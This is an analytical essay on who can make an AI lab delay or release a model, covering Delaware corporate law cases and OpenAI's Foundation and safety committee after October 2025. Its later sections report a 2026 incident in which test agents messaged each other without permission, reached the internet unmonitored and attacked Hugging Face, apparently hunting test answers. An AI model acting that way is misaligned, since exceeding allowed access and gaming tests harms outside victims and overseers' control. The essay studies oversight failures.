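Tight public budgets may not explain the conduct of a half-public AI lab, because most of the public owners in the study were local governments and the lab could still raise money from investors. The difficulty of punishing public owners probably would apply, because a federal regulator that fined the lab would reduce the value of the public's own shares. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic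 conclusions. His results don't show that private labs behave well, but they make it doubtful that removing the private owner would solve the problem.

### What limits a government

Lin's ruling shows that courts can stop a state from punishing a lab, but it took more than five months and left the second designation in place, while the June export order lasted less than three weeks. Courts are therefore a better check on a long campaign against a company than on a sudden order to withdraw a model. This means a government can act quickly against a real danger, but a lab may also have to withdraw a safe model before a court rules.

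A government also has trouble finding out what is happening inside a lab. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of security failures, two of which nobody had detected when they happened (Fortune, 2026). The labs still evaluate their own models, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. An official who relies on their reports is much like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory. Rules about finished products are of limited help because, as Verfassungsblog (2026) argues, they can't reach many of the choices people make inside AI companies. Inspectors with a right to enter, or auditors of the kind Toner wants, would reduce the problem if they had enough expertise.

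The government's orders in 2026 also did little about the race between labs that supposedly makes government necessary. Lutnick's letter bound only Anthropic, so customers could move to OpenAI or Google while Fable and Mythos were unavailable. A general law could bind every US lab, but it couldn't bind Chinese ones without an agreement between the two countries.

Governments' aims change, and the labs try to influence them. Experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be using their warnings about AI to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A few months after his administration took two models off the market, Trump was calling for the industry to police itself on safety, as KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports. A fine can persuade two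 competing labs to wait only if both expect that the government will still want to impose it when their models are ready.

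## What a majority owner can lawfully require of a board

If a shareholder with most of a lab's votes told the directors to hold back a new model, they could lawfully refuse, and the lab might release the model before the shareholder could persuade or replace them. Such a shareholder can't take a model off the market by letter, as the US commerce secretary did at Anthropic.

### Why the majority can't give orders

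OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, like most large US corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a board in charge of each corporation's "business and affairs" unless the law or the company's charter makes an exception. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, but according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook, every US state has an equivalent rule.

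In 1906, the English Court of Appeal ruled that a majority of shareholders could not force a company's directors to sell its business. A shareholder named McDiarmid wanted the Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate to sell to another company, and a shareholders' meeting agreed by 1,502 votes to 1,198, or about 56%. The directors thought the sale was a mistake and refused to carry it out. The company's articles (its founding rules) gave management to the board, and shareholders could remove directors only with three-quarters of the votes, according to Quimbee's *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co. Ltd. v Cuninghame*. The court treated the articles as a bargain among all the shareholders, including those who had voted against the sale, so a bare majority couldn't rewrite them.

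A board's freedom to refuse a majority owner's instructions partly protects the other shareholders, so there is less reason for it when one owner holds all the shares. Under the standard articles that many British companies use, shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can direct the board to take a particular action. The sole owner of a British lab, as Google is of DeepMind, could give the board binding instructions if the lab's articles include that rule.

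### Owning all of a lab, or nearly all

In 1986 the pipeline company Panhandle Eastern owned all of Anadarko, an oil and gas producer, and was about to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own shareholders. The day before the distribution, Anadarko's board met to approve new contracts with Panhandle. Anadarko later alleged that one of them settled Panhandle's debts to Anadarko for less than ten cents on the dollar. Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that approving unfair contracts would breach their duty to the people about to become shareholders. Three directors, all from Panhandle's group, outvoted the other two to approve the contracts, then resigned. The new board voted unanimously to cancel the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

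Anadarko lost, even though the contracts were obviously one-sided. In the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp*, Walsh (1988) wrote that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders". The directors owed no duty to future shareholders until those shareholders had their shares. If a parent wants its wholly owned lab to wait three months, the lab's directors should therefore consider what is best for the parent, even if waiting would hurt the lab.

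A parent has to be more careful once anyone else owns a share. Sinclair Oil owned about 97 percent of a Venezuelan subsidiary, Sinven, and had it pay $108 million in dividends from 1960 to 1966, according to Quimbee's *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien*. This was more than Sinven earned in those years. Francis Levien, a minority shareholder, argued that Sinclair had drained the company because it needed cash. The Delaware Supreme Court let the dividends stand in 1971 because the minority received its 3 percent of the money, about $3.2 million.

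Sinclair had also made Sinven sell oil to another company in the Sinclair group, which paid late, and Sinven didn't enforce the contract. Sinclair gained something that the minority shareholders didn't share, so the court required Sinclair to prove that its conduct was fair, and it couldn't. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Sinclair Oil Corporation v. Levien* (1975) upheld damages of $711,095.86 for the late payments. Casebriefs' *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* summarises the test as whether the parent dealt with itself to the detriment of the minority.

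A safety delay would usually pass that test. Suppose a parent owns 60 percent of a lab and a three-month delay costs the lab $500 million. The parent bears $300 million of the loss and the other shareholders bear $200 million, in proportion to their stakes. But suppose the parent also sells a competing model, which earns an extra $400 million while the lab's model is off the market. The parent then gains $100 million overall, while the other shareholders still lose $200 million. The parent may sincerely be worried about safety, but a court would have good reason to ask for proof. Microsoft and Google both own large stakes in other companies' labs while building their own models, so this conflict could easily arise if either had control.

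Under current Delaware law, the parent can protect itself in advance by getting approval from a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. Either would take time, and the directors or shareholders might well say no.

Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court's 1971 Opinion in Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (2008) quotes a view that the case allows "selfish" ownership as long as the minority benefits in proportion, though courts later developed other limits on majority shareholders. The same leniency covers an owner who wants safety for the public's sake, since judges don't usually ask why an owner wanted a loss that it shared with the minority.

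### Replacing the directors

A majority owner can't overrule the board, so its obvious option is to replace the directors. In an ordinary Delaware company, whoever holds most of the votes can remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason. The owner can do this by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it.

A staggered board is much harder to change. Its directors serve overlapping terms, and shareholders can remove them early only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter allows removal without cause. If a third of a nine-member board comes up for election each year, a majority owner needs two elections to win five seats. If the next annual meeting were two months away, the owner would have to wait about fourteen months.

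If a special class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove her without cause. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote therefore does not let them remove a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust just because they disagree with her.

Even if a majority owner succeeds in replacing the directors, the new ones must decide for themselves. In a partly owned company they owe duties to every shareholder, and a director who said she approved a delay simply because the owner told her to would strengthen the case of anyone suing. The owner can choose directors who already share its view of the risk, and that is usually enough to get the decision it wants.

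### Agreeing on a veto beforehand

An owner can also try to get an agreement that requires the board to seek its consent before taking certain actions. Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, signed such an agreement with his company in 2014, the day before its shares began trading. It listed eighteen kinds of action that required his written approval, including adopting a budget, appointing or removing senior officers and borrowing more than $20 million. By 2024 Moelis owned about 6.5 percent of the equity and had 40.4 percent of the votes.

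A shareholder challenged the agreement, and Laster (2024) struck down most of it in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Laster was a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. He wrote that with so many approvals required, "the Board is not really a board". The company had argued that every contract limits a board, even an exclusive deal with a supplier. Laster answered that courts can tell a commercial contract from one about who governs the company. On that reasoning, a cloud provider could probably lawfully require a lab to run certain safety tests as a condition of renting it computers.

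Moelis could have had nearly all the same powers if he had put them in the company's charter. Section 141(a) allows exceptions in the charter, which the public can read before buying shares. Laster pointed out that the board could even have issued him a single golden share with those rights attached.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18) to the state's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, effective 1 August 2024. It lets a company agree with a shareholder to take a particular action, to avoid it, or to get consent first. The contract can't contradict the company's charter or contain anything that would be illegal in a charter. A lab could now promise its largest investor that it won't release a model above a certain level of ability without the investor's approval, or that it will let outside testers examine the model first.

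The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision in January 2026 without saying he was wrong about section 141(a). It held that the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The delay wouldn't have mattered if the agreement had been void, but the court considered it only voidable because the company could have reached the same result lawfully. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) describe this test in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*.

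In May, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the ruling to another company in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (2026). Wagner had challenged three consent rights without alleging that anyone had used them. The court distinguished a challenge to a contract's wording from a challenge to how someone used it, so a shareholder might still sue over an actual veto, though the 2024 law has removed the main ground for such a suit. BRP had already softened its agreement to let the company act without consent if its independent directors unanimously believed, in good faith, that it should. An AI lab could copy that clause to let its independent directors override the owner's veto only if they all agreed.

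In Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*, the law professor Ann Lipton said that the Moelis ruling, together with one approving Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, suggested that the justices could start giving controlling owners more leeway. But a consent right has to be in place before a dispute starts, because a board that has just refused a three-month delay is unlikely to sign a contract giving the owner power to impose one.

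### Can a board get rid of its controller?

Directors sometimes try to weaken an owner before it can replace them. In 2018 Shari Redstone controlled about 79.6 percent of the votes at the broadcaster CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only about 10.3 percent of CBS's equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which National Amusements also controlled. On 13 May, a committee of independent CBS directors decided that the merger was bad for the other shareholders. The directors feared she would replace them and force it through.

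The committee proposed a dividend of new voting shares to every shareholder. Nobody's economic stake would change, but National Amusements would fall to about 17 percent of the votes. On Monday CBS asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering until the board could meet on Thursday. On Wednesday, about an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had changed CBS's bylaws by written consent. A dividend would now need the support of 90 percent of the directors at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. That meant thirteen of CBS's fourteen directors, so the three who were National Amusements' own could block it.

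Bouchard (2018), in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, refused to restrain Redstone. He thought the directors had a plausible complaint, but CBS couldn't cite any case in which a court had granted what it wanted. Courts had previously recognised a controlling owner's right to move first to protect its control. He also thought a court could undo the damage later by setting aside an unfair bylaw, reversing the improper removal of a director or giving a remedy for an unfair merger.

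The board voted for the dividend that evening, with the support of every director not affiliated with National Amusements, according to the Associated Press (2018). The vote still fell short of 90 percent. The two sides settled before trial, and CBS and Viacom merged in 2019.

Kotler and McDonald (2018), in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*, expected such cases to become even rarer. (Their law firm represented National Amusements.) They read the decision as requiring "truly extraordinary circumstances" before a court restrains an owner from protecting its control. A board may still be able to dilute an owner who threatens a serious breach of duty, and courts sometimes reverse an owner's actions. In 2004 a Delaware judge struck down bylaw changes Conrad Black had made at the newspaper publisher Hollinger because they were part of a course of misconduct. Still, Redstone blocked CBS's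 directors in only two days, even though they had good lawyers, a unanimous independent group and a few days' head start.

### The owner wants to wait three months

Suppose a lab's board wants to release a model next week, and the owner wants to hold it back for three months. The table assumes that the owner has no right of consent. If it had one that covered releases, it could block this one.

| Lab | Lawful route | Time needed | Who could sue over the delay |
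|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned | Replace the directors by written consent | Hours or days | No minority shareholders; customers might sue over broken contracts |
| 60 percent owned, ordinary board | Replace the directors or change the bylaws | Days if private; perhaps three weeks or more if listed | Minority shareholders |
| 60 percent owned, staggered board | Win two annual elections, or try changing the bylaws | More than a year for a new majority, in most cases | Minority shareholders |
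| Public benefit corporation, 60 percent owned | The same as for other 60 percent owned labs | The same | Minority shareholders; only those with large enough holdings can sue over the public purpose |

At the wholly owned lab, the directors would probably give in before the parent had to replace them. The parent's shareholders might complain about the lost income, but they would be challenging a decision by the parent's board, and courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains.

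The estimate of three weeks for a listed lab comes from a question the CBS case left open. CBS argued that federal rules required National Amusements to send shareholders an information statement 20 days before its bylaw change took effect. The case settled before a judge ruled on this. A 20-day wait would be far too long if the lab released the model in seven days.

A bylaw like Redstone's could be quicker than replacing directors, and it might work even against a staggered board. Delaware law allows bylaws to set out officers' duties and to require more than a simple majority of the board for a decision. A 60 percent owner with two allies on a ten-member board could try to pass a bylaw that bars officers from releasing a frontier model without the approval of 90 percent of the directors. Its two allies could then block a release. There seems to be no case about a bylaw like this, and a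 court might decide that it took too much of the board's authority or that the owner had used it unfairly. The owner also couldn't pass the bylaw alone if the charter requires more than 60 percent of the votes to change the bylaws.

At a lab with a 60 percent owner, the minority shareholders' lawsuit would probably fail unless the owner gained something from the delay that they didn't. Their case would be weaker still at a public benefit corporation, because its directors have to consider the people the model might harm. But this duty doesn't help the owner get the board to delay. Directors who honestly believe that releasing the model would cure diseases or keep a less careful rival from winning can say they have weighed the public interest too. Delaware's courts will accept that judgement if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person could have agreed with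 it.

A shareholder who thinks the directors got that balance wrong needs at least 2 percent of the shares to sue or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares. Members of the public cannot bring such a case, even if they think the model is dangerous.

### The owner wants to release now

If the owner wants to release a model and the board wants three more months of tests, the owner can use the same powers over the board, but delay now favors the board because the lab doesn't release the model while the two sides argue. With a staggered board, the directors could finish the tests long before the owner could win a majority of seats. The same staggered board would also let reckless directors ignore a cautious owner for a year, so anyone designing a lab's board has to guess whether the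 owner or the directors are more likely to be reckless.

A veto doesn't help an owner who wants the lab to release a model, because it can only block actions. Section 122(18) seems to permit a contract with the owner that obliges the lab to release its models on a schedule, though it would be odd for a careful board to sign one.

At a wholly owned lab, cautious directors have almost no legal grounds for blocking a release the parent wants. They can refuse to break the law, warn the parent that a disaster would hurt it too, and resign, perhaps publicly, but the parent can appoint directors who will approve the release the same day.

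The directors of the 60 percent owned lab could try to dilute the owner by issuing new shares, as CBS tried to do. They would have to show that the owner threatened a serious breach of its duties, and wanting to release a profitable model early probably isn't one, since all the shareholders would share the profits. A public benefit corporation's board might have a slightly better argument if the release clearly went against the company's stated purpose, but no court seems to have decided this. Dilution wouldn't work at Anthropic, because new ordinary shares wouldn't weaken the founders' or the trust's special shares.

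The directors would have a stronger case than CBS did on whether the harm could be undone. Bouchard refused to step in partly because he could reverse the owner's actions afterwards, but no judge can get a model's weights back once a lab publishes them. The directors would still need to show that forcing the release was probably a legal wrong, and that the harm would fall on interests the court protects. Under the test Bouchard applied, a judge considers harm to the public only when weighing the consequences of an order. Danger to the public doesn't by itself give a board a claim against its owner.

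An owner who carelessly forces the release of a dangerous model is also unlikely to owe the other shareholders damages. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, a controlling shareholder can owe the company or its investors damages for breach of duty only if it was disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. People outside the company whom the model harms would have to use other laws to recover damages from the owner.

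## Whether a controlling body learns of danger in time: OpenAI since October 2025

An owner can use its votes or veto only if it knows there is something to decide. OpenAI is probably the fullest test of this, because the OpenAI Foundation has unusually strong rights over safety but exercises them through part-time directors. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models, apparently without resistance. But in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked another company for about two and a half days. OpenAI took roughly a week to realise the agents were its own.

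### What the attorneys general negotiated

OpenAI's first reorganisation plan, in December 2024, would have had a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit ran charitable programmes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because the nonprofit is a charity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state. After talks with both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the recapitalisation, a rearrangement of who holds which shares, on 28 October 2025.

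The nonprofit still gave up its direct management of the old company and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. In exchange it received ordinary stock, 26 percent of the total at the time, and a warrant that brings it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution.

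The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares. As long as it keeps them, only the Foundation can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Group also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

The Foundation can also remove directors, as can holders of two-thirds of the shares, though the shareholders can remove only up to a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, the other shareholders held 74 percent between them. If the Foundation voted against a removal, about nine in ten of their shares would have to support it, so they would need Microsoft's 27 percent. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

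On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a three-month delay would cost shareholders $5 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a disaster, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger. OpenAI's directors have to ignore the loss, though they could still argue that releasing the model sooner would help humanity, or that the revenue would pay for more safety research. The rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

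The SSC became an independent oversight committee of the nonprofit's board in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. The committee can halt even a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Its mandate also covers safety practices during a model's development, so in principle it can look into training and internal tests.

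Kolter can attend all meetings of the Group's board and receives whatever information its directors receive. If managers don't tell those directors about a problem, he won't learn of it this way. The committee can ask for more, because the Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board makes the final decision.

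| What the Foundation may do | Whether managers have to approach it first |
|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the Group's directors | No; the Foundation acts on its own initiative |
| Refuse a new mission, a major sale or new voting shares | Yes, before the Group acts |
| Halt a release | In practice yes, because the SSC reviews models before release |
| Oversee safety during training and internal testing | Unclear; the published terms don't say which tests need approval |
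| Use the Group's staff, research and models | No; the Foundation has to ask |

### The committee's delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, reports that he said nobody had pushed back.

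This is fairly strong evidence that the committee's power is real. When the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they had to take him back within days, but Kolter's committee asked for something much smaller and got it. The requests for data also look like the best option for an uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory, which is to refuse approval until the subordinate produces evidence.

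Kolter was describing his own committee's work, although he was under oath. It isn't clear which models he meant, how long they waited or whether OpenAI would have delayed them anyway. Some of the delays may have come before the recapitalisation, because he has led the committee since 2024. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive. A two-week wait for missing test results is weak evidence of what would happen if the committee wanted to hold back OpenAI's most important product for six months.

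### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data, during tests of their hacking skills. They gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and were apparently looking for the answers to one of the tests. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

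Several people at OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) quotes a New York Times investigation that reported the employees' warning.

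| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Top executives, who replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible |
| 12 May | Agents began to leave messages for one another without permission | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team that saw some of this activity |
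| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff, who decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing | Security leaders, who didn't know how much the agents were communicating |
| 10–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Nobody had yet traced it to OpenAI |
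| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI began to stop the tests and traced the attack to its agents | Security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | The SSC, which was overseeing the review |

The last row shows the earliest public sign that the SSC knew anything. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight, and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI goes through the warnings one by one but never mentions the SSC.

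If managers told the committee nothing before the attack, the committee lacked information. If it had heard that agents were reaching the internet and let the tests go on, it used bad judgment, which more staff or better reports wouldn't necessarily fix. The first explanation seems more likely, because even the leaders who handled the outage didn't understand what the agents had been doing. But only OpenAI can settle this, and it could easily publish the date the committee first heard.

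A committee that heard about the 27 June alert would have had about two weeks to stop the tests before the attack, so time was not really the obstacle. Instead, the on-call staff made the decision. They had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because they were looking at the evidence and nobody above them knew there was a choice to make.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It says that the incident "should never have occurred", that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and that it failed to pass warnings to the right people. It attributes part of this judgement to hindsight. That is reasonable for the first messages in May, since a stray note from an agent might not look alarming, but it is a weaker excuse for ignoring a written warning about monitoring.

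### A model that OpenAI never meant to release

The agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the SSC would not have learned of the model through release reviews, however well the committee conducted them.

The right to stop a release also keeps the committee informed in a way that oversight of testing doesn't. Managers need the committee's approval to release a model, so they have to show it their results, and the model waits if they send nothing. An internal test normally goes ahead unless somebody objects, so managers who say nothing about it still get to run it, even if they had no intention of hiding anything.

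Suppose a problem reaches the directors on the committee only if an engineer recognises that it is serious, a manager tells the executives, and an executive tells the directors. If each of them does so 70 percent of the time, the committee hears about only 34 percent of problems (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the engineer can write to the committee directly, it hears about 70 percent of them, but it would also get more false alarms and need someone to sort through them.

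Even then, part-time directors couldn't supervise tests as they happened. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A board committee could hardly meet that quickly. It could do more good by setting rules in advance, such as a ban on testing a model's hacking skills unless a monitoring system is running.

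That rule might well have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the version it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A committee could have asked whether the monitors covered the riskiest tests without knowing anything about message boards or the agents' plans. The two employees had raised almost the same question with executives, so the answer was available inside the company before the attack.

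OpenAI's written policies also focus more on releases. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough, does cover models used internally. But as of September 2026 OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025, so it didn't reflect the SSC's position under the new structure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code. This policy mostly covers models available to outsiders, and it is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaking under the California law. So the threat of a fine is strongest for releases, which the SSC was already likely to be told about.

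Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model in February. OpenAI disputes the accusation.

After the attack OpenAI showed that it can slow down. For two weeks it paused training on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that the large run resumed on 28 August. The pause was expensive and seems sincere. But OpenAI had also just concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it isn't clear whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

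OpenAI has since required its monitors to run whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. It also invited four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to work inside the company and assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These changes address the failures much more directly than a new board power would. The outside assessors would be especially useful to the SSC if they could report to it without going through OpenAI's managers.

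### Nine directors on both boards

By September 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the Group's board. These nine therefore appoint themselves to the Group's board and can remove themselves from it. They have separate legal duties in each role, and the attorneys general required annual training on handling those duties. At the time of the recapitalisation, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the result largely consistent with the status quo and noted that the boards were virtually identical.

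OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards "to avoid fragmented governance". Overlap does help with information, because a director who sits on both boards hears about the Group's plans and problems first-hand. The directors of a fully separate foundation might be more independent but hear about everything late. Overlap doesn't help, though, when the Group's own directors don't know about a problem.

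The critics are more convincing about the directors' independence. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, from campaigners for stricter oversight, points out that the chair of both boards, Bret Taylor, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. It also reports that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own stakes in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. None of this shows that a director put money ahead of safety, but a rule against considering shareholders' profits is hard to enforce when directors have their own reasons to want OpenAI to grow.

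The attorneys general asked for a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI chose Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who joined on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He sits on the SSC with Kolter and can attend the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The appointment looks like a real improvement, although *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum and suspects, perhaps rightly, that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the attack. Christiano's research makes him unusually well placed to ask about internal tests. He also advises the US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI, which reduces the conflict of interest but also limits what he can learn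 there.

Two people still can't review everything that happens in a company running thousands of agents. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC with oversight, although it had hired people for grants and operations. The Foundation also had no chief executive. It may have oversight staff that OpenAI hasn't announced. But Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he meant that literally, the Foundation was relying on the company it is supposed to oversee.

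The Foundation could afford its own staff. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and forty specialists at a hypothetical $1 million each would cost $40 million, or 4 percent of that minimum. Its agreement with California also entitles it to borrow the Group's employees for free. Borrowed employees would know the systems best, but they would depend on the Group's managers for promotion. A mixture of the two would probably work better than either group alone.

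The committee also depends on employees who are willing to report problems. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had been involved in investigating the attack. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, the dispute may make other employees more reluctant to report problems.

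OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's work to other groups. *OpenAI Report Card* says this happened just before the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary, says it happened afterwards. If the earlier date is right, the reorganisation may have made the warnings easier to miss.

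### California sues the Foundation too

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

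Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The Foundation's part-time directors could not investigate 80 incidents themselves, but they could easily see a pattern if they received the full list.

The two sides also describe the discovery of the attack differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own security alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face. Either way, the agents had finished the main attack several days earlier.

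OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems without permission. But Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, and other labs' failures don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

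Bonta is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He could have tried to enforce the 2025 agreement, which sends disputes to the same court, but he might then have had to prove what the SSC knew or what its unpublished powers are. The laws he chose let him challenge the company's conduct directly. The agreement entitles his office to meet quarterly with the Group's senior staff and twice a year with a committee of the Foundation's directors. He still had to issue subpoenas, and he alleges that OpenAI answered them with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

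California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, but it could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to how it works. An order that binds the Foundation could matter more than the money if it required the directors to demand regular reports on internal tests.

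The Florida Attorney General had also named the Foundation as a defendant in a separate complaint in June. These suits give the Foundation's directors a new reason to find out what happens inside the Group, but they also give the Group's lawyers a reason to be careful about what anyone writes down, which could make that harder. No court has yet decided whether the Foundation is responsible for the attack.

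### The missing report and a stock listing

OpenAI has called its structure the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. On paper, the Foundation's power to halt releases is a good argument for this claim. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that OpenAI has complied with the part of the agreement covering that power. It considers OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three other parts: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the Group's directors be independent. Not For Private Gain is judging from outside, and one terrible incident doesn't prove that directors thought about profit. But OpenAI hasn't published the documents it could use to answer the criticism, including the contract that gives the SSC its approval right.

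An annual report would be an obvious place to answer it. The agreement requires the Group to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the recapitalisation, no report seems to have appeared. The agreement doesn't set a date, so OpenAI might argue that it still has until the end of the year. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions count as "safety and security", when the SSC has used its powers, and when it learned of the incidents before the attack.

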